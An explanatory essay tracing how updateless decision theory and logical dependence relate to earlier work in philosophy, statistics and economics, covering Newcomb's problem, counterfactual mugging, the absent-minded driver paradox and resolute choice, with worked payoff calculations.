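# Did academic philosophy anticipate updateless decision theory and logical dependence, and what delayed their combination?

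## Newcomb's problem, updateless choice and logical dependence

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of what an agent ought to do given its beliefs and wants. Wei Dai posted it in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It combines two ideas. The first is that an agent should choose a whole policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every situation or observation it might encounter, and should judge that policy by the beliefs it had before receiving any evidence. The second is that a choice is the output of a computation, and that other things can depend on this output even though the choice does not cause them. Academic philosophers had been writing about rational choice and prediction since well before 2009, so the question is how close they had come to each idea and what delayed the combination.

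### Causal and evidential decision theory

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The conditional credence Cr(S | E) is the credence in S supposing E is true, and it equals Cr(S and E) divided by Cr(E). An agent updates on E by adopting Cr(S | E) as its new credence in S. For instance, someone who sees a fair coin land tails moves from a credence of 0.5 in heads to 0. An agent's prior is the set of credences it has before updating.

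A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use, because an act can be evidence for something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next but does not influence it.

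Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Its weights are credences conditional on the act:

EU(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × U(A and S)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Here the states K are ways the world might be that the act cannot influence, and they keep the same weight whichever act is under consideration:

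EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × U(A and K)

The two formulas usually agree. The standard case in which they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised. Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) recounts. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

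| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy and wrote only of "enormous confidence", so later authors supply their own. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz uses a credence of 0.95 that the forecast is right. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. With these prizes, any credence above 50.05% is enough to make one-boxing the better choice under EDT.

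A causal decision theorist treats the contents of the box as a state that the choice cannot influence. Let p be the credence that the million is there. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 for any value of p.

Schwarz gives an argument for that answer. Suppose a friend can see into the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave you richer. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so you can take both boxes without waiting for the signal. One-boxers reply that they almost always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but nobody concludes that flying business class makes people rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can still hold that it is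 rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made, although one-boxing itself remains irrational.

In a second version of the problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. The predictor has put it there only if it predicted that the agent would see it and still leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who sees the million is certain it is there whichever act they perform, so taking one box no longer provides evidence for it, and EDT and CDT both favour taking $1,001,000 over $1,000,000. Schwarz accepts that verdict in *On Functional Decision Theory*, while granting that nearly everyone who takes one box here gets a million and most of those who take both get $1,000.

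The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy raises the same conflict without a predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes two identical deterministic agents who must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Mutual cooperation pays each agent 2 and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Let p be the probability that the other agent cooperates. A causal decision theorist holds p fixed and values cooperation at 2p and defection at 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defection is always worth 1 more. But the two agents run the same procedure on the same problem, so the outcomes 3 and 0 cannot occur. The evidential formula therefore values cooperation at 2 and defection at 1. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses monetary payoffs instead, in amounts that give the agent the same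 payoff table as Newcomb's problem.

### Counterfactual mugging

An agent following either EDT or CDT first updates on everything observed and then picks an act. The opaque-box problem and the copy case don't bring this out, but Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted on LessWrong in March 2009, describes a case where it matters. Omega, an honest and accurate predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay the $100 on tails.

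| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the expected value of being a payer is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so anyone who wants money would prefer to be one. After the coin lands tails, the credence in heads is 0, so the $10,000 no longer counts, and the choice is between losing $100 and losing nothing. A causal decision theorist refuses, and so does an evidential one, because paying is no longer evidence of any gain.

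Someone who knew of the game in advance could precommit to paying, fixing their future action by an outside device or by resolve. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you fail to pay Omega. Nesov rules out precommitment by stipulating that you first hear of the game after the coin has landed. He also stipulates that Omega will never return, so you can't be paying in order to gain in future rounds. Any reason to pay must therefore come from the way you make decisions.

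The answer also depends on what else the prior contains. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If an agent initially assigns probability q to meeting No-mega and 1 − q to meeting Omega, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × q. Paying is better only when q is below about 0.33. An agent who chooses this way keeps to the chosen policy even after meeting Omega and learning that No-mega is absent, so later evidence does not undo the harm from a badly chosen prior.

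### Two separate ideas

Updatelessness means choosing the policy that looks best given one's initial beliefs and then following it, whatever one has since observed. Logical dependence, also called logical causation or subjunctive dependence, holds between facts that depend on the output of the same computation, although none of them causes the others. Soares and Fallenstein treat the two as distinct insights behind Dai's theory, and their examples show that an agent can have either without the other.

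Updatelessness is enough in a case called counterfactual blackmail. An AI system has grown rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher who can predict its behaviour perfectly from its source code may release a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million within a day. The researcher dislikes risk and releases the virus only when sure of payment. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a system that follows CDT pays, which is why it gets blackmailed. The result changes if the system chooses between policies from a point before the researcher obtains the code. It would lose $100 million under "always pay" but nothing under "never pay", because the researcher would not release the virus. This comparison needs only ordinary causation, since the policy affects the code and the code affects the researcher's forecast. A version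 of CDT that ranks policies instead of acts therefore refuses to pay.

The copy version of the prisoner's dilemma requires only logical dependence. Neither agent has observed anything it would need to set aside, so updating makes no difference. If the two have existed separately from the start, there was also no earlier moment at which one choice could have caused both actions. The reason to cooperate is that the same procedure determines both moves. Soares and Fallenstein argue that CDT agents go wrong by imagining a change to the physical output of one machine while the other stays as it was, when they should imagine a different output from the algorithm that both machines run.

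In a variant of the blackmail story, updatelessness without logical dependence is not enough for the system to refuse. Suppose the researcher bases the forecast on a fresh instance started from the system's original source code. Nothing the system ever chooses has a causal effect on that instance, so a system that ranks policies by their causal effects would now pay. To refuse, it has to treat the instance's behaviour and its own as outputs of the same algorithm.

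Logical dependence also differs from correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one works out 6288 + 1048 and shows 7336, we can be fairly sure what the other will show, because both compute the same function. They contrast this with the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so on the standard reading EDT recommends against it. But the lesion, unlike a predictor or a copy of the agent, doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, an agent considers what would follow if its decision function gave a certain output. Such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion problem.

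The case for paying in counterfactual mugging draws on both updateless choice and logical dependence. The 2010 LessWrong post *Another attempt to explain UDT* explains that the agent should pay because its decision logically affects both the heads world and the tails world, the two worlds have equal weight, and learning that it is in the tails world does not change those weights. An agent who accepts only logical dependence still updates on tails and gives the heads world no weight. Updatelessness alone may also be insufficient. If Omega based its forecast on a scan made before the agent's first choice, an updateless agent who counts only causal effects would calculate that a policy of paying has an expected loss of $50 and no gain.

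### Dai's rule

The online *Timeline of decision theory* dates Dai's post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, to 13 August 2009, five months after Nesov's. The name "updateless decision theory" came later. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, a program S that receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output Y. The world is also a program, or a list of candidate programs, some of which call S. The choice of Y changes how those programs run. It also affects programs that call a different subroutine, S′, that always gives the same output as S. Dai calls these wider effects "logical consequences", and they cover both copies and predictors.

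In the 2009 version, the algorithm takes the one input it has received, estimates how all the world programs would run for each output it might return, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never sets the probability of some worlds to zero and rescales the rest. Dai applies this algorithm to counterfactual mugging, with heads and tails swapped from Nesov's version and $100 in the agent's account at the start. If Omega's forecasts are perfect, an agent that pays ends with $0 in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. One that refuses has $100 in both, so the difference is again $4,950. If Omega's forecasts are imperfect, paying still has the higher expected value as long as it raises the chance of a forecast of payment by more than one percentage point.

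Choosing one output at a time turned out to have a flaw, which Dai reported in February 2010. Suppose Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each $10 only if one picks option A and the other picks B. Copy 1, asking what its choice of A implies about copy 2, gets no useful answer. If it implies A, both get nothing. If it implies B, then choosing B implies A by symmetry, the two options look equally good, and both copies may settle on A. The repair is to choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once, for example "A on 1, B on 2". In this form the rule has four steps:

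1. List every possible input-output map, that is, every policy the algorithm might be carrying out.
2. For each map, estimate how each world that the agent initially thought possible would go if the algorithm implemented that map, including what copies and predictors would do.
3. Compute the expected utility of each map, using the prior probabilities of those worlds.
4. Take the best map, look up the input actually received, and do what the map assigns to it.

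McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets both versions out formally. For the later one, let f be an input-output map, E a possible combined history of all the world programs, U(E) its utility, and M(f, E) the probability of that history if the algorithm implements f. Then

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

and on receiving input X the algorithm returns f*(X), where f* is the map with the highest value. The sum contains no term for the observation. Almost all the difficulty sits in M, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition". It has to supply probabilities for what follows logically from a choice when the agent cannot work out every consequence, and Dai left the question of how to do this open.

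Despite the name, an updateless agent responds to evidence, because the map it chooses may assign different actions to different inputs. In Dai's second example, an agent draws without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw it announces a probability of red, and its score rewards accurate probabilities. The map with the best average score assigns 1/2 to the first draw and 4/9 to the second if the first ball was red, as ordinary updating would. The two methods differ only when what the agent would do in one situation affects the outcome in another.

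### Four grades of anticipation

An earlier author may have come near to this theory in several ways, and it is easy to mistake one for another. The following grades separate them:

- Same verdict: the author recommends the same action in a particular case, such as one-boxing or cooperating with a copy.
- Same rule: the author states a general procedure that matches Dai's, or one of its two parts, across cases. "Choose the plan that is best by your prior, and keep to it" would be an example.
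- Same reason: the author also defends the verdict or rule on the same grounds, for instance that one's decision and the predictor's forecast are outputs of one computation.
- Same combination: the author puts updatelessness and logical dependence together in a single theory.

A shared verdict is weak evidence of a shared idea, because most of these problems offer only two options and an author with quite different views has a good chance of choosing the same one. EDT and FDT both favour cooperation with a copy, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that this result is not new. The evidential decision theorist cooperates because cooperation would be good news, and the same reasoning leads them not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is enjoyable and harmless. Even a causal decision theorist can praise the disposition to one-box, so someone who read only that praise in an old article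 might mistake its author for a forerunner of Dai.

Some verdicts are better evidence of an author's reasoning than others. One-boxing when both boxes are transparent, or paying Omega after tails, contradicts both CDT and EDT, so an author who recommends either must have some further idea. That idea may still differ from the ones behind updateless decision theory. The post *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* derives the same recommendations from something like cooperation with one's past self, which it presents as a consideration from outside decision theory. An evidential decision theorist who ranked policies using the prior would also pay Omega, because the policy correlates with the forecast, and would not need any view about computations.

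## Choosing a whole plan in advance in statistics and economics

### Wald's decision functions

Statisticians were ranking whole policies almost sixty years before Dai's post. The mathematician Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistics on this practice in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald 1950). A decision function is a policy for running an experiment. For every set of results the experimenter might have so far, it specifies whether to stop or go on, what to observe next, and which conclusion to adopt on stopping. Wald's problem is which decision function the experimenter should adopt before any data exist.

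Wald assigns a loss to each wrong conclusion and a cost to each observation. The risk r(F, δ) of a decision function δ is the expected loss plus the expected cost if F is the true probability distribution of the observations. Wald proposes to judge a decision function entirely by its risk. In one of the book's examples, an experimenter wants to know whether the mean of a normal distribution is below zero. Two rules each take nine observations, but one uses their average and the other their median. Wald compares the rules by working out how often each would err for every possible value of the true mean, without considering any particular set of nine results.

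An experimenter who has a prior over the possible distributions can average the risk and adopt the decision function with the lowest average, which Wald calls a Bayes solution. This is half of updatelessness, because the experimenter chooses the policy that looks best from their initial beliefs. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Decision function* describes choosing a decision function to minimise risk as a basic problem in statistics.

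### Savage's choice for a lifetime

Leonard Savage extended the idea from experiments to decisions in general. In *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972), first published in 1954, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. If the omelet is spoiled, the cook will face a further decision about breakfast. Savage reduces this chain of decisions to a single choice by replacing the act "break into bowl" with plans such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast".

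Savage sums up the approach in the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasts it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". At the extreme, a person would consider every possible policy for the rest of their life and choose one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous", but only because nobody could do it, since people cannot plan even a picnic that way. They must therefore apply the principle only to small, manageable problems, and Savage could give no exact criteria for selecting these. *Making decisions in large worlds* later took this restriction as a reason to look beyond Bayesian decision theory for a general account of rational choice.

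Within a small problem, however, Savage writes that "acts and decisions, like events, are timeless". The person makes one decision that covers every contingency, which comes close to Dai's rule. The payoff table for counterfactual mugging even fits Savage's format, with "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked" as the acts and the two sides of the coin as the states.

Savage and Dai differ on which beliefs to use when choosing a policy. Savage's lifetime policy runs "at least from now on", so the person chooses it with their present beliefs. In Nesov's story, you first hear of Omega after the coin has landed tails, so if you chose a policy from then on, you would give heads no weight. Dai's algorithm uses the prior, however late the problem comes up.

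### Why planning and updating usually agree

You can use evidence by fixing a complete strategy at the start, or by waiting, updating on what you observe, and then choosing an act. In most problems both methods lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose a buyer must accept or reject a lot of goods after inspecting one unit. Good lots contain 10% defective units, bad lots contain 50%, and the two kinds are equally likely. Accepting a bad lot or rejecting a good one costs $100. Always accepting and always rejecting each have an expected cost of $50. Accepting if the unit is sound and rejecting if it is defective costs $30 on average, and the reverse costs $70. A buyer who waits until after the inspection to decide will reach the same policy as one who chooses the cheapest plan in advance. After seeing a sound unit, the buyer has a credence of about 0.36 that the lot is bad, and accepts. After seeing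 a defective one, the credence is about 0.83, and the buyer rejects.

The general proof is short. Let f be a policy, X an observation, f(X) the act that the policy assigns to it, and S a state of the world. Then

EU(f) = Σ Cr(X) × [Σ Cr(S | X) × U(f(X) and S)]

where the outer sum runs over observations and the inner sum over states. The bracket for a given observation depends on f only through the act assigned to that observation. The weight Cr(X) in front of it is the same for every policy. You can therefore maximise the whole sum by maximising each bracket separately, and the act that maximises a bracket is the one an agent would choose after updating on X.

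The result also holds when early acts affect later observations, as when Wald's experimenter decides what to measure next. We can show this by working backwards from the last choice. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, state the general version as a well-known result: if a decision maker has perfect recall, meaning they remember everything they have learned and done, a strategy is optimal exactly when they would never gain by changing it partway through.

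The proof fails if a predictor responds to the policy, and it can fail in two places. One is the weights, which change when there are two transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. An agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 when it sees the million is certain to see the million, so Cr(full) = 1 and the policy is worth $1,000,000. If the policy is always to take both boxes, Cr(full) = 0 and the agent gets $1,000. Within the bracket for "full", taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more, but choosing it reduces the weight of that bracket to zero.

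In counterfactual mugging the coin is fair whatever the policy, so the weights on heads and tails do not change. The failure is inside the brackets, because the payoff on heads depends on what the policy does on tails. An agent who maximises only the tails bracket ignores that effect.

Wald takes the class of possible distributions as given, and Savage's states are independent of the act. Under those assumptions, an experimenter who recalculates after seeing the data will arrive at the act that the original policy prescribed, so whether to keep to the policy is not a practical question. This is one good reason why updatelessness could seem unnecessary for decades, even to people whose work was ranking policies.

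### Time inconsistency in economics

Economists also studied plans that people later want to abandon, a problem they call time inconsistency. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955–56), Robert Strotz analysed the time inconsistency that arises from how a person discounts the future. Suppose someone gives money a weight of 1 if they receive it today, 0.5 if tomorrow, and 0.4 if the day after. On Monday, $10 on Tuesday is worth 5 to them and $15 on Wednesday is worth 6, so they plan to wait for the $15. On Tuesday, the $10 is worth 10 and the $15 only 7.5, so they take the $10.

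Strotz recommended precommitting where possible, and otherwise choosing the best plan among those the person will actually carry out. If they could also have $5.50 on Monday, they should take it, because if they wait they will end up with the $10 on Tuesday, which is worth only $5 to them on Monday. Piccione and Rubinstein describe the person in this framework as a collection of separate selves, none of whom can control what the later ones do. Strotz therefore treats Tuesday's preferences as a fact to plan around. Carrying out Monday's plan despite those preferences is closer to what McClennen later called resolute choice.

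Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found a different source of inconsistency in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain. If people expected no dams, they would not build there. But once there are houses, protecting them is worth the expense. People foresee this and build, and the government then pays for the dams. A government that takes the best available action at each date ends up worse off than one known to follow a rule of never protecting the flood plain.

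The problem arises because other people forecast the government's policy and act on the forecast, as the researcher does in the blackmail case, and not because the government's tastes change. Kydland and Prescott had thus found a practical case in which the best policy differs from the best act at each point, with ordinary house-builders as the predictors. They concluded that governments should follow rules, and that institutions should make the rules hard to change. They suggested, for example, a two-year delay before new legislation on monetary and fiscal policy took effect.

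That remedy is precommitment, which stops the official from protecting the houses but does not show that an official free to protect them would be rational to refuse. The account also requires only ordinary causation, because builders respond to what they have learned about the government. Kydland and Prescott therefore anticipated ranking policies in a world with forecasters, but they did not anticipate logical dependence or the updateless reason for sticking to the best policy.

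### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 paper describes a case in which a plan conflicts with later reasoning even though tastes don't change and there is no forecaster. A driver sits in a bar planning the trip home. Taking the first exit off the highway leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. Taking the second leads home and is worth 4. Driving past both leads to a motel and is worth 1. The two junctions look alike, and on reaching one, the driver can't remember whether they have already passed the other.

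Because the driver cannot tell the junctions apart, the plan must be the same for both. Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1. The driver can do better by randomising. If they continue with probability p at each junction, they get home with probability p(1 − p) and reach the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

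Now the driver reaches a junction. They knew this would happen, so they have learned nothing new about the road. Let α be their credence that this is the first junction. If they reconsider p for this junction and any later one, the expected payoff is

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

The second term covers a driver already at the second junction, who gets 4 by exiting and 1 by continuing. The expression is greatest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α), which equals 2/3 only if α = 1. But a driver who follows the plan reaches the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so α = 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6, and the expression is greatest at p = 1/3. By this calculation, switching from 2/3 to 1/3 raises the expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, but a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every junction averages only 1.

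Part of the mistake is to hold α at 0.6 while changing p, since α = 1/(1 + p). The only value of p that the driver would still endorse after working out the matching α is 4/9.

| Probability of continuing | How the driver arrives at it | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Best plan at the bar | 1.33 |
| 4/9 | Stable when reconsidered at a junction | 1.19 |
| 1/3 | Reconsidering the best plan with α = 0.6 | 1.00 |

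So making the driver's beliefs consistent with the policy is not enough to make him keep to the plan. The average over junctions is also the wrong quantity to maximise, because it gives a trip that reaches both junctions twice the weight of one that ends at the first exit. Trips that end at the first exit have a payoff of zero, so the driver at a junction gives too little weight to the risk of exiting too soon.

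Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between two principles. One is that you need not re-examine an optimal plan if neither your information nor your tastes have changed. The other is that you should maximise expected payoff, given your beliefs, whenever you act. They wrote that commitment to the best advance plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior", yet they had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. One option they raised was to give up maximising expected utility at an intersection, on the grounds that Savage's states must be independent of the act, whereas "being at the second intersection" depends on it. This independence assumption is the one that fails in the agreement proof. They identified it twelve years before Dai's post but did not build a general decision theory from it.

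Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same journal issue with *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997). They accept that the considerations at the bar and at the junction differ, but deny any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one junction can determine only the action taken there, and should treat the behaviour at the other junction as fixed while recognising that the same reasoning will apply at both.

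Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction, so that α is again 0.6. Exiting now gives 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, for an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing from the first junction leads to the second, where the driver gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, an average of 2. Continuing from the second gives 1. Continuing now therefore also averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver is indifferent and has no reason to depart from the planned odds. With any other value of p at the other junction, one of the two actions would be strictly better, so the best plan is the only one the driver has no reason to depart from.

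The test is less helpful if the driver cannot randomise. The best plan is then always to continue. But a driver who expects to continue at the other junction has α = 0.5, so exiting has an expected payoff of 2 and continuing a payoff of 1. A driver who expects to exit at the other junction must be at the first one and should continue, so neither policy passes the test. Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that they considered this version the strongest form of the paradox in their reply to the commentators, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997).

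In other problems, a plan can pass the test without being good, even when the agent can randomise. Two choices can each be the best response to the other while a different pair would give a better result, and an agent who reconsiders one choice at a time will never move from the worse pair to the better one. Aumann and colleagues answered that an absent-minded driver can coordinate the choices at the two junctions only at the planning stage.

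Several other commentators reached the best plan by different routes. Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), argues that a properly formulated problem never puts two decision points on one path into the same information set (a set of situations the agent cannot tell apart). He instead models the driver as two agents, each taking the other's behaviour as given. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the resulting game has an extra equilibrium in which one agent exits and the other continues. Its average payoff is 2, which no absent-minded driver can achieve. After reviewing all the replies, they were "still confused" about the resolution.

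This exchange is a closer precedent for updatelessness than anything in Wald or Savage, because the participants argued directly about whether to follow the plan or recalculate. Most of them endorsed the planned probabilities. But Aumann and colleagues defended the plan by showing that a driver who updates and considers only the present action has no reason to depart from it. Dai later endorsed the plan for a different reason, asking in a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* why they had not simply told the driver to carry it out.

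### Recovering the best plan with causal decision theory

Aumann and colleagues' calculation can be read as CDT combined with a theory of self-location (how confident to be about which of several indistinguishable situations one is in). Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this method extends. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might make its forecast by simulating the agent. An agent who has credence 0.5 that they are the simulation can reason causally that one-boxing would put $1,000,000 in the box if they are simulated and would cost them $1,000 if they are not. One-boxing is then better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

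Piccione and Rubinstein had in effect proved the general result for exact copies in 1997. CDT permits the policy that was best in advance if the agent divides its credence among the situations in proportion to how often it expects to be in each, as with the driver's 0.6. CDT may also permit worse policies.

Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors and other agents who are not exact copies. They describe each one by a function that gives its probability of taking a given action for each policy the agent might have. One example is a twin who must choose twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and whose chance of cooperating is a given function of the agent's own. The agent can model the twin as running three simulations of the agent on each occasion, then copying the majority five times out of six and doing the opposite otherwise. There are six simulations and one original, so the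 agent assigns credence 1/7 to being the original.

Some curves do not match any such set of simulations. If the function is differentiable, there are still beliefs about self-location under which CDT permits every policy that was best in advance. "Best in advance" here has an evidential sense, in which the agent's policy counts as evidence about what the predictor or twin will do. If the function has jumps, there are cases where no reasonable theory of self-location can guarantee this, so a causal decision theorist who wants the updateless verdict in those cases can't get it by adjusting beliefs about where they are.

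## Resolute choice and the rationality of keeping to a plan

From the early 1980s, philosophers argued about whether a rational agent can carry out a plan after its benefits have arrived and only its drawbacks remain. Their examples resemble Newcomb's problem, except that the other party detects the agent's intention or character instead of predicting the agent's choice.

### The toxin puzzle and Parfit's hitchhiker

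In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Kavka imagines a billionaire who will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will reach your account hours before the time for drinking, and you can keep it without drinking.

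You would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But at midnight you already know that by tomorrow afternoon, drinking the toxin can only make you ill. If you are planning to change your mind, you do not intend to drink. The contract also forbids hypnosis and precommitments, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink the toxin. Kavka concludes that people cannot form intentions at will, any more than they can believe whatever they like. Intentions rest on reasons for acting, and although you have excellent reasons to intend to drink, you have no reason to drink.

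Evidential reasoning doesn't help either. Kavka's character remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes to find that earlier recipients of the offer won the money if and only if they drank. But a private investigator reports that there were no earlier recipients, or that the winners drank less often than the losers.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a similar difficulty. Your car has broken down in the desert at night, and the only other driver there will take you home for a large reward. You have no money on you, so you can only promise to pay on arrival. You are a hopeless liar, and you never do what you believe will be worse for you. Once you are home, paying would be worse for you, so you know you would break the promise. The driver can tell that you are lying and leaves you there. The case became known on LessWrong as Parfit's hitchhiker.

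Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally. The stranded traveller has good reason to become someone who keeps promises, but this doesn't make it rational to pay once home. Parfit (2001) defends the distinction in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill your children one by one unless you open the safe. You take a drug that makes you temporarily insane, and the robber leaves because he sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational. But under its influence you burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them, and Parfit thinks it absurd to call that rational.

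This became the usual academic answer. David Lewis applied it to nuclear deterrence, holding that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do so. Causal decision theorists apply it to Newcomb's problem when they recommend a disposition to one-box but not the act of one-boxing.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Edward McClennen rejected that answer in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The book is about dynamic choice problems, the term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses for cases in which each choice seems to suit a person's concerns but the series of choices serves the person badly.

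In a small decision tree, Strotz's impatient person can take $5.50 on Monday, $10 on Tuesday or $15 on Wednesday. They give money a weight of 1 if it comes today, 0.5 if tomorrow and 0.4 if the day after. The table applies these weights and assumes that on Tuesday they still give full weight to money received on Monday.

| Outcome | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday | Who ends up with it |
|---|---|---|---|
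| $5.50 on Monday | 5.5 | 5.5 | Sophisticated chooser |
| $10 on Tuesday | 5 | 10 | Naive chooser |
| $15 on Wednesday | 6 | 7.5 | Resolute chooser |

A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and drops it when another looks better, and so ends up with the $10. A sophisticated chooser follows Strotz's advice to consider only plans they will carry out, and takes the $5.50. A resolute chooser plans to wait for the $15 and does so, even though they would take the $10 if they chose afresh on Tuesday.

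McClennen describes the differences between these choosers using four conditions on which plans are acceptable:

- Simple reduction: if the agent makes a single choice at the start and chance settles everything else, a plan is acceptable exactly when its probabilities of outcomes are acceptable compared with those of the other plans.
- Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence: a plan is acceptable in a tree exactly when it would be acceptable if the agent had to settle the whole plan in one choice at the start.
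- Dynamic consistency: at any later choice point that an acceptable plan can reach, the rest of a plan leading there is acceptable exactly when the whole plan was acceptable at the start.
- Separability: at any choice point, the rest of a plan is acceptable exactly when it would be acceptable in a new problem that began there and had the same future.

The naive chooser violates dynamic consistency, since on Tuesday they reject the rest of a plan they accepted on Monday. The sophisticated chooser violates the coincidence condition, because they would choose the $15 if one binding choice on Monday settled everything, but in the actual tree they take the $5.50. The resolute chooser satisfies both conditions but violates separability. In a new problem that began on Tuesday they would take the $10, but here they wait because they are partway through a plan.

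McClennen wanted to defend people who violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, not to solve problems with predictors. Under this axiom, roughly, a preference between two gambles should not depend on an outcome they share. The four conditions together imply the axiom, so McClennen had to reject at least one of them. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a chapter of the 1990 book, McClennen argues that a sophisticated chooser who violates the axiom can end up paying an entrepreneur a modest fee for a service they could have performed themselves. They would have been better off without the fee however events turned out.

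*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains that an agent who gives up separability can no longer use dynamic programming, which finds a good plan by working backwards from the last choice. This method assumes that the best way to finish depends only on what lies ahead. The same assumption supports the proof that planning and updating agree in ordinary statistical problems.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

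David Gauthier came to a similar view through moral philosophy. *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two kinds of people who meet in prisoner's dilemmas. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever is individually best, which means defecting. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people who seem likely to cooperate and defects against the rest. People in his model are "translucent", meaning others can often, though not always, tell which kind they are.

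The model can use the copy case's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a straightforward maximizer deceives one of them. A constrained maximizer then has an expected payoff of

1 + rp − (1 − r)q

A straightforward maximizer expects 1 + 2rq, so the constrained disposition is better when p/q is greater than 2 + (1 − r)/r. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, for example, the constrained disposition yields 1.3 and the straightforward one yields 1.2. If q rises to 0.3, the straightforward maximizer does better, with 1.3 against 1.25.

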